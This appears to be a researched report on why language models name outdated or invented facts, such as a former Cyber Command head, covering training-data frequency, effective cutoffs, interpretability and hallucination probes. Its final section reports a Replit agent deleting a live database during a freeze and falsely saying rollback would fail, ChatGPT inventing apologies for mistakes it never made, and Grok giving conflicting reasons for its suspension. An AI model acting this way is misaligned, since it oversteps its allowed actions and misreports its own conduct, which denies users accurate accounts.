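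Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model has to store more facts than it has independent directions in its internal representation, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. In their account, repetition strengthens a fact, and a larger model spreads facts out more, so typical interference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of available dimensions. The model recalls a fact if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. They offer this explanation as a motivation for their formula, and the data do not prove it. It is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's guess that limited capacity causes invented references.

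The number of publications on a topic is a poor measure of how often a given reference appears in training text. A broad topic has more publications to remember, but it also has a few widely cited classics, and a model asked for any ten references will tend to name those. The Cyber Command question has only one correct answer, so a model can't choose the part of the subject it knows best.

*NanoKnow* (2026) avoids this problem by studying nanochat, a small open model whose training text is public. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were supported by 51 or more training documents as on those supported by one to five. Accuracy also rose with the number of supporting documents when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, even though the model could have copied it from the passage.

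Models sometimes learn rare facts and forget common ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model's knowledge of facts every 20,000 steps during pretraining. Between one test and the next, the model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared no more than ten times and forgot about 5% of those that appeared over a thousand times. A model might therefore learn Rudd's name from a handful of articles, or forget it later in training.

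*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect of name frequency on a different task. The researchers gave OLMo-3-7B-Think 100 documents to reason about, then gave it versions with invented names. If familiarity with names helps, accuracy should drop most for documents full of frequently mentioned names. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is only weak evidence against frequency bias in recall, because the answers were in the documents and the test used the average frequency of single names, which had been the weaker predictor for Kandpal and colleagues.

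### Effective cutoffs

These counts treat a fact as fixed. The head of US Cyber Command changes, so the age of the training text matters too, and a model's stated cutoff gives only the date of the newest text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. It can be years earlier than the stated cutoff.

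They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average pretraining penalty, so it is low when a model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The estimated knowledge cutoff for models trained on a collection called the Pile was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in it. For the RedPajama model it was mid-2019, although its training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

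Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training text why a model's knowledge can be out of date. First, Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that most developers use, contains a lot of old material even in its new releases. A 2023 release held versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Second, the software that developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023, and many of the old ones appeared more than once. The developers of another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained, and a model trained only on that collection had an effective cutoff of about January 2020.

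Removing duplicates from training data can make a model's knowledge less current. The Pile's makers deliberately included three copies of its 2020 Wikipedia snapshot. A model trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff, because old pages from the web archive then carried more weight.

By contrast, perplexity on New York Times articles began to rise in early 2020 for models whose web data ended then, as their stated cutoffs would suggest. A newspaper publishes an article once, whereas encyclopaedia editors keep rewriting the same page, and old versions remain all over the web. A model can therefore be up to date on one kind of source and years behind on another.

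A page about US Cyber Command copied between 2018 and early 2024 would name Nakasone as commander. If such copies outnumber newer ones in the training data, a model with a stated cutoff in 2025 could still give his name. But Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict whole passages, not which answers they give, and a change of commander alters only a few words on a page. The models they tested are also several generations old, and developers of later models may filter their training text better.

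Outsiders often cannot check how recent a newer model's training data is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a downloadable model's release date limits how recent its data can be, but that the release date is less reliable for a model available only through a company's servers. It adds that a single declared cutoff date is hard to interpret in either case.

### Models tested on changes of office holder

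Mousavi and colleagues (2024) built DyKnow, a test in which models complete sentences such as "The president of Italy is". It compares the answers with Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorts them into correct, outdated and incorrect. Ordinary accuracy scores don't separate outdated answers from incorrect ones.

Evaluation methods can also mislabel answers. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), five graduate students reviewed 1,000 answers from eight models. They agreed with only 67% of the "correct" labels assigned by DyKnow's method. When the researchers also made the models give a start date and checked it, agreement rose to 98%. The "incorrect" labels remained unreliable, although agreement with them rose from 32% to 58%.

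*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides wrong answers to 3,511 questions about heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners, calling outdated names "stale recall" and invented names "confabulation". Llama 2, with a training cutoff in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, so the cutoff alone explains the error. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, nearly two years before the cutoff, so the model's training text should have included reports of his departure and his successors.

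A model might name a former office holder because it never learned the newer name, or because it learned both and favours the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024. They compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names for a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and for one that began with "As of" and a date in the new holder's term. They counted a case as a conflict between two stored facts if the model favoured the old name for the plain question and the new name for the dated one.

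All four models preferred the older name in 53% to 54% of the changes, which is close to an even split. Conflicts made up 4% to 10% of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name with reasonable probability. They were most common for heads of state, at up to 23.5%.

| Model | Conflicts among newer names it could produce | Conflicts resolved by a short date cue | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact |
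|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The high figures for the date cue partly reflect how Hossain and colleagues chose their cases. They selected cases in which one way of stating the date already made the newer name more likely, then tested another way of stating it. The weaker effect of an instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact" is more informative, since a user who wants the current commander is likely to write something like that.

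Most outdated preferences did not meet the definition of a conflict. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name for roughly 4,700 changes, but only 596 of these were conflicts. In the rest, either the model could not readily produce the newer name or adding the date did not make that name more likely than the old one. For Cyber Command, adding "as of April 2026" should therefore help only a model that has learned about Rudd, and it may not help if the model learned of the appointment too weakly.

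The researchers suspected that models favor older names because those names have had more time to accumulate mentions, but they did not count mentions in the training text. Different models had trouble with different facts. Of 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. This may partly reflect different training cutoffs, since Mistral and Llama, whose data seem to be more recent, shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Assistants may therefore not all give the same wrong commander. All four were small models without post-training, and when they wrote freely, the output was often not a name.

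### How a common association displaces a rarer one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for one way a model can give a common answer instead of a correct one. One of several conditions in a question dominates, and the model gives an answer that suits only that condition. For instance, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

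The group measured the effect in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on artificial statements, all of them true by construction. Each pair of statements shared most of its words but had one distinguishing part and a different answer. One statement might link "Happy New" with "Year", for example, and the other "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". The researchers made one kind of statement between 2 and 100 times as common as the other and recorded how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question. They divided this by how often it gave the common answer to the common question, to allow for facts it had not learned at all. The resulting rate, *R*, followed

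*R* = α log(*P*/*P*c)

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and *P*c are constants that depend on the setup. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 thus adds as much to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The relation cannot continue indefinitely, because the model cannot give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

The error rate also rose as the shared wording got longer relative to the distinguishing part. A single word such as "African" is easy to overshadow. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The researchers used the constants from the artificial data to predict the error rates of models they fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks about times, places and logic. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate.

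Larger models also made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger model compresses its training text more efficiently, and so absorbs rare patterns into common ones. This may be compatible with the better recall that Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found in larger models, because the experiments measure different things. A larger model may store more rare facts overall and still confuse a rare fact more often with a similar, common one. The evidence on model size comes from small artificial datasets and fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it is a weak basis for predictions about today's largest assistants.

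In the invented passages about Cyber Command, the ratio of Nakasone to Rudd is 120 to 1, slightly beyond the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their law would apply best to "Who commands US Cyber Command as of October 2026?", where the rest of the question could overshadow the date, the short part that distinguishes it. The question without a date is worse, because it has no distinguishing part.

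### Key frequency and task frequency

The theory of calibrated models left open how common a wrong association has to be before a model follows it instead of the correct one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose an answer in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They suggest that a model answers a question in two steps. It first picks out a key (a feature of the question that suggests what to do), then retrieves a task (the relation or procedure that goes with that key).

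Key frequency is a key's share of all key occurrences in the training text. Task frequency is the share of that key's occurrences that appear with a given task. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of the pair. For example, if a misleading key makes up 0.2% of all key occurrences and appears with the wrong task 90% of the time, the frequency of that pair is 0.18%. If the right key makes up 0.1% and appears with the right task 20% of the time, the frequency of that pair is 0.02%, so the wrong pair is nine times as frequent.

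Their theorem puts the ratio of the two answers' probabilities at roughly this or higher:

*P*(wrong)/*P*(right) ≳ (frequency of wrong pair ÷ frequency of right pair) × (confidence of wrong path ÷ confidence of right path)

The last factor compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer, and the researchers assume it is at least one. The wrong answer is therefore more likely whenever its pair is more common. This result follows almost directly from another assumption, that once a question has suggested two candidates, the rest of its wording favours neither. Hu and colleagues also describe a looser version in which the wording can help the right answer, but only by a limited factor, so the wrong answer is still more likely if its pair is common enough by comparison. With the invented counts, a date in the question would have to multiply the odds in favour of Rudd by more than 120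 to make him the more likely answer.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on current models with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contained a description that suited both, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The models had no web search. In one condition the prompt gave only the two names, and in the other it also included both scientists' profiles. The researchers separately tested each model's knowledge of the deciding fact for each scientist.

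| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors with profiles | Errors despite knowing both facts, as a share of errors with names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
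| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. They had the facts but didn't use them when they had to choose. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a good deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates may be partly because the researchers used it to write the questions.

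A second test used 500 questions about everyday choices in which the obvious answer conflicts with a practical requirement. A question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away helped inspire the test. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice for such a short distance, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini made 18 errors, GPT-5.2 made 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. The researchers wrote and filtered the questions to tempt models into giving the obvious answer, so these error rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

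Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply naming the more famous scientist, measuring fame by the views, length and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. They conclude that the errors come from a person's link to a particular award, institution or role, not from general fame. If the same holds for Cyber Command, Nakasone's association with the post would contribute more to wrong answers than his overall prominence.

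That conclusion is an inference, because the researchers had no access to the models' training text and did not measure how often any key or task appeared in it. The results show that models can fail to use facts they have. These errors fit the theory's explanation, but they could also have another cause, such as difficulty handling negative statements.

### Experiments that alter the training text

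Researchers can fully control how often a person appears in training data by inventing the people. In a synthetic biography experiment, they generate thousands of fictitious people with birthdays, employers and home towns, and choose how often each one appears and in what words. None of these people is already famous, and no one's birthday is harder to learn than anyone else's.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used this method to study how wording affects recall. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports their finding that a model could answer questions about a fact only if its pretraining data stated the fact in several different phrasings, and that more variety improved recall markedly. Fifty copies of one press release about Rudd's appointment may therefore improve recall much less than fifty separately written articles, although a simple count would be the same for both.

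*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models learned facts about individuals during training. The models first learned which attributes were common in the population, then made little progress for a while, and only later linked individuals with their own attributes. During the middle period, their predictions reflected the group rather than the person, much as chatbots described a retired Air Force general as a former pilot. This period was shorter when the training data included some "celebrities" who appeared more often than others. An uneven distribution can thus speed up learning at first, even if it later favours the common names. The models began to invent facts confidently about people absent from the training data at about the same time as they began to recall facts about the people in it.

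Fine-tuning a model on new facts after pretraining can make it less accurate about others. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, identified which facts a model already knew, then fine-tuned copies of it on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts. The models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As they learned them, they made more errors on other questions, including some they could answer before. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm, but by then the models had learned few of the new facts. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what their models remembered about the old ones. Briefly fine-tuning a model on Rudd's appointment could therefore correct that answer but introduce errors in others, though neither group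 tested replacing an office holder in a large commercial model.

The order in which training data states a fact can also matter. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as a name followed by a description. The models could give the description when asked about the name, but when asked who fitted the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people, and was much more reliable at naming celebrities' parents than at naming the celebrities from their parents.

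This failure concerns what a model learns from training. Berglund and colleagues noted that models can reverse a statement when it appears in their prompt. Golovneva and colleagues later reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training models on text in both normal and reversed order. Ordinary text also states many well-known facts in both directions, which protects those facts from this failure.

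An official biography gives the name "General Joshua M. Rudd" first and then his post, whereas the user's question gives the post and asks for the name. Many articles must mention Nakasone's name and post in both orders, but a model trained on only a little text about Rudd may have learned his name and post in only one order. It might then answer "What post does Joshua Rudd hold?" correctly and still name Nakasone when asked who commands US Cyber Command. Displacement would also produce this pair of answers, because Rudd's name is linked to one prominent post, but several names are linked to that post. Researchers would need an office that has had only one holder to tell the two explanations apart.

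## Measurements inside the model

In the studies of training data, researchers infer what happens inside a model from its answers. Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity while it answers, then change that activity and see whether the answer changes. This requires the model's parameters, so most of the work covers small open models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also studied its own models.

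### Features and attribution graphs

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention components copy information from one token's list to another's, while groups of artificial neurons process the information at each token. The model computes its scores for the next token from the last token's list after the final layer.

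Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list of numbers *x* as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

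*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a pattern, each *a* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises inaccurate sums and sums that use many patterns, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers read the passages in which a feature is active and label it. The label is only an interpretation, so they test it by steering. They add or subtract a multiple of the feature's pattern from the list and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

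To follow the effect of one feature on another, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a simplified copy of a model, which they call a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention components but has features in place of neurons. The copy is imperfect. For a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or completed with at least 80% confidence.)

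To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms, or "error nodes", that make the copy's output match the original's exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and an attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes in a graph and about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The error nodes have no interpretation, and because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

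*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph describes only the copy, so the researchers also swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

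The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that a mechanism exists in some cases but not how common it is.

### Familiar names and the tendency to decline

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format. Haiku had no information about that name but completed the sentence with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

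In the graph for the apology, features related to sport raised the scores of sports' names, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and raised the score of the apology. The "can't answer" features appear to be on by default, since they received input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further.

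When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this account, an assistant tends to decline by default, and a familiar name suppresses that tendency.

A name can be familiar to a model that lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that he did not write. It declined the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while no "known answer" features were active for Batson.

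| Question about | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | A hallucination |
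| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features substantially | Eventually a refusal |

Most of these results support the account, but the third contradicts a simple version of it. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism.

### Steering in open models

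Researchers had already found similar features in open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active for one group than for the other.

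The best features worked across all four categories and were in the middle layers. A feature for unknown things was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also active more often for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs.

In a steering test with 100 questions about unknown things, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from using that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The added pattern was about twice as large as the list of numbers it was added to, so this was a heavy intervention. The effects were weaker in the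 larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the pretrained Gemma model, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the pretrained model already distinguished names it could recall facts about from names it could not, and that post-training connected refusal to this distinction. They also found that strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced later components' attention to the name, a part of the mechanism that attribution graphs leave out. Those components normally retrieve facts about the name.

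*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that not every model declines by default. It tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first token of each reply, it compared the highest score for any token that begins an abstention with the highest score for any other token. Answering usually had a smaller lead over abstaining when the question was unanswerable, but it still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

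In these models, the components that promote an answer had most of their effect in earlier layers. The components that promote abstention acted mainly in roughly the last fifth of the network and were often too weak to reverse that effect. Moderately strengthening the abstention components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%.

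Both accounts may be right about the models they describe. Haiku had different post-training, and Nguyen and colleagues measured whole components, each of which can carry many features. Their unanswerable questions had no definitive answer or lacked a necessary document, whereas the Haiku question involved an unfamiliar name, Batkin. They also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "General Nakasone".

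### Detectors that read internal activity

If a model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, a detector could use that difference to warn the user. The usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

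Ferrando and colleagues got a score of 0.73 from a single feature in a small Gemma chat model, using only questions the model attempted. The feature is also active in ordinary text about things that are undisclosed or under investigation.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers to flag false names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each item as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also adjusts the model's parameters, which can alter its output. The comparison method, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

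| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe | Errors the stronger probe caught, at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes carried over well to the medical and mathematical tests, which covered new subjects and were not part of the training data. They carried over less well from short answers to long ones. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

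The probes also worked on text written by other models, with scores typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect something general about factuality. It also means that a high score is weak evidence that the model that wrote the answer had its own internal signal that the answer was wrong, since a probe on another model processing the same text performs nearly as well.

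On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer as soon as its probe score passed a threshold and substituted "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones, and the researchers consider the method too unreliable for products.

A probe trained on both wrong answers and refusals might detect only that the model is about to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with a Llama model that refused 62.9% of the questions in one set. With the refusals left out, the probe kept about 83% of its advantage over predictions based on the wording of the question. Llama therefore seems to have separate signals for refusal and error. The paper argues that a single refusal signal fits Qwen3 better,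 but Qwen3 refused only 1.7% of the same questions, too few for a good test.

Other researchers have tried to narrow the signal down to particular neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict hallucinations, and that they could already do so after pretraining. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two small Gemma models. Two to nine neurons out of 348,160 were enough to detect errors better than chance, but for Gemma 3 4B the AUROC ranged from 0.97 on biomedical questions to 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

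The 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 were not a unique location for hallucination. The activity of 19 closely tracked that of neurons outside the selection, and none of the 22 was selected for all three question sets. Switching off the nine neurons selected for trivia questions lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Because accuracy fell and the scoring counted refusals as wrong, the experiment does not show that these neurons produce false answers.

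### Errors that resemble correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. A model can use that link to answer correctly that he studied there, or to answer wrongly that he was born there. The two answers may look much the same inside the model.

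To separate such errors from blind guesses, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's probabilities by more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated. The best probe scored 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.69 on these. The model's probability for its answer scored 0.86 on the other errors but 0.49, no better than chance, on associated ones.

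The labelling method guarantees some similarity between associated errors and correct answers because it selects errors that depend heavily on attention to the subject's name. But the similarity also appeared when the researchers disturbed other parts of the model. For example, the internal patterns for the subject's name were close in size to those for correct answers.

These results are compatible with Obeso and colleagues' high scores. If a detector scored 0.93 on 84% of errors and 0.69 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.89, high enough to obscure the weakness. The 0.93 and 0.69 come from separately trained probes, so this calculation is only an illustration. The weakness matters more for well-known subjects, because associated errors made up 29% of wrong answers about the most popular subjects and about 1% of those about the least popular.

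*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar pattern in controlled experiments. Errors that came from misleading correlations in training data were often highly confident, hard for probes to detect, and still present in larger models. Obeso and colleagues also say their method is weak at detecting false relations between real things, because such an answer may contain no invented name for the probe to flag.

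### A familiar institution with an unknown commander

The known-entity mechanism may help explain why a model answers the Cyber Command question when it should abstain. "US Cyber Command" is a familiar name, so it could activate "known entity" features and suppress the tendency to decline, even if the model has no information about the current commander. This is an inference from experiments with other questions and has not been tested. The closest parallel is the Karpathy example, in which Haiku recognized his name but could not name a paper he had written.

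A model with a cutoff before Rudd's nomination might treat "Joshua Rudd" as an unfamiliar name, much as Gemma did with new song titles. But a user who asks "Who commands US Cyber Command?" doesn't mention Rudd, so the question may contain nothing unfamiliar to the model.

Familiarity would explain why the model gives a name at all, but the choice of Nakasone would come from associations in its training text. Because that text clearly answers the question, the "known answer" features might be more active than they were for Karpathy and closer to their level for Jordan. A probe might also miss the error, because "Nakasone" would probably be what Cheang and colleagues call an associated error, though they did not test outdated answers separately from other associated errors.

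Researchers could test the inference on an open model with a training cutoff before March 2026. They could ask it who commands US Cyber Command and who commands an invented body, such as "US Tidal Command", and compare how strongly the "known entity" features activate. They could then weaken those features while the model answers the question about the real command. If it kept naming Nakasone at every level of weakening that left its other answers intact, familiarity with the institution would not be what stops it from abstaining.

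## What a model's explanation of its own error is worth

A user who finds out that Nakasone has left the post may ask the assistant why it named him. The assistant's reply, called a self-explanation, might attribute the error to the training cutoff or a mix-up between two generals, and it will usually sound reasonable. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and the user can't tell from its wording whether it is.

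### What happens when a user asks why

When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the software adds the question to the conversation and runs the model on the whole text again. The model writes an explanation token by token, just as it wrote the name. It has the words of its earlier answer but no log of how it arrived at them. It also has no copy of its training data, so it can't check how many passages name Nakasone. If it writes that older articles dominated its training data, it is giving a common explanation for this kind of error, which may well be true but which it has not checked.

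When a model explains an earlier answer in the same conversation, it can draw on more than the answer's words. The software stores or recomputes the model's internal numbers for each token of that answer, and attention components can copy information from those numbers into the explanation. A faithful account is therefore possible in principle, but experiments are needed to show how much of this information models use. In a new conversation that leaves out the old answer, the model has none of this information.

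A model can also explain an error it never made. In a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the writer started new conversations with ChatGPT, with no chat history, and asked it to apologise for imaginary mistakes. When told that it had recommended a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up, ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had relied too heavily on charisma and physical presence. It also explained why it had supposedly advised trading a cow for three beans. When the writer accused it of releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, it listed steps it claimed to be taking already to remove them.

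A model might treat such messages as jokes and play along, but ChatGPT also accepted an ordinary complaint about advice it had never given. When the writer complained that it had told them to plant radishes too late, ChatGPT apologized and explained that it had given generic timing better suited to frost-sensitive crops such as tomatoes. The explanation is sensible and specific enough that someone who saw only the apology would have no reason to doubt it.

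The post does not report how many attempts each example took, so it doesn't establish how often ChatGPT accepts a false premise. But its examples show why a leading question is a poor way to investigate an error. The question "Did you say Nakasone because your data is old?" already contains an explanation, and the model can simply agree. It may also agree if the user suggests instead that it confused the commander with the national cyber director.

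### Explanations in reported cases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a programming tools company. An agent is a system in which a language model can run commands as well as write text. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

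The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. He could have checked the agent's claim against Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as stating that a rollback also reverses database changes. The company's chief executive confirmed that one click could restore a project.

A log of commands can confirm that the agent deleted the data and that earlier queries had returned nothing, but not that it "panicked". That word comes from stories of people who made mistakes under pressure, and it may describe nothing in the model. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what led to the deletion. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Challenging it makes sense if that means checking the documentation, but a model can also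 change a correct answer when a user objects to it.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, without giving an official reason. The AFP report *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* lists some of the explanations Grok gave. One, given to users, was that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Another, given to an AFP reporter, was that a July update had loosened its filters and led to flags for hate speech. Other replies mentioned technical bugs and incorrect answers that users had reported.

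The reasons also varied by language. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found a post in French that attributed the suspension to statistics on race and homicide, and one in Portuguese that suggested bugs or mass reports. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok did not know the reason. Musk is not a neutral source, and several of Grok's reasons could be partly true together, but a system with access to the actual reason should give roughly the same one in French and in Portuguese. Users can therefore easily check an explanation by asking for it several times in separate conversations. If the explanations conflict, users have reason to distrust them all, though agreement does not show that an explanation is right.

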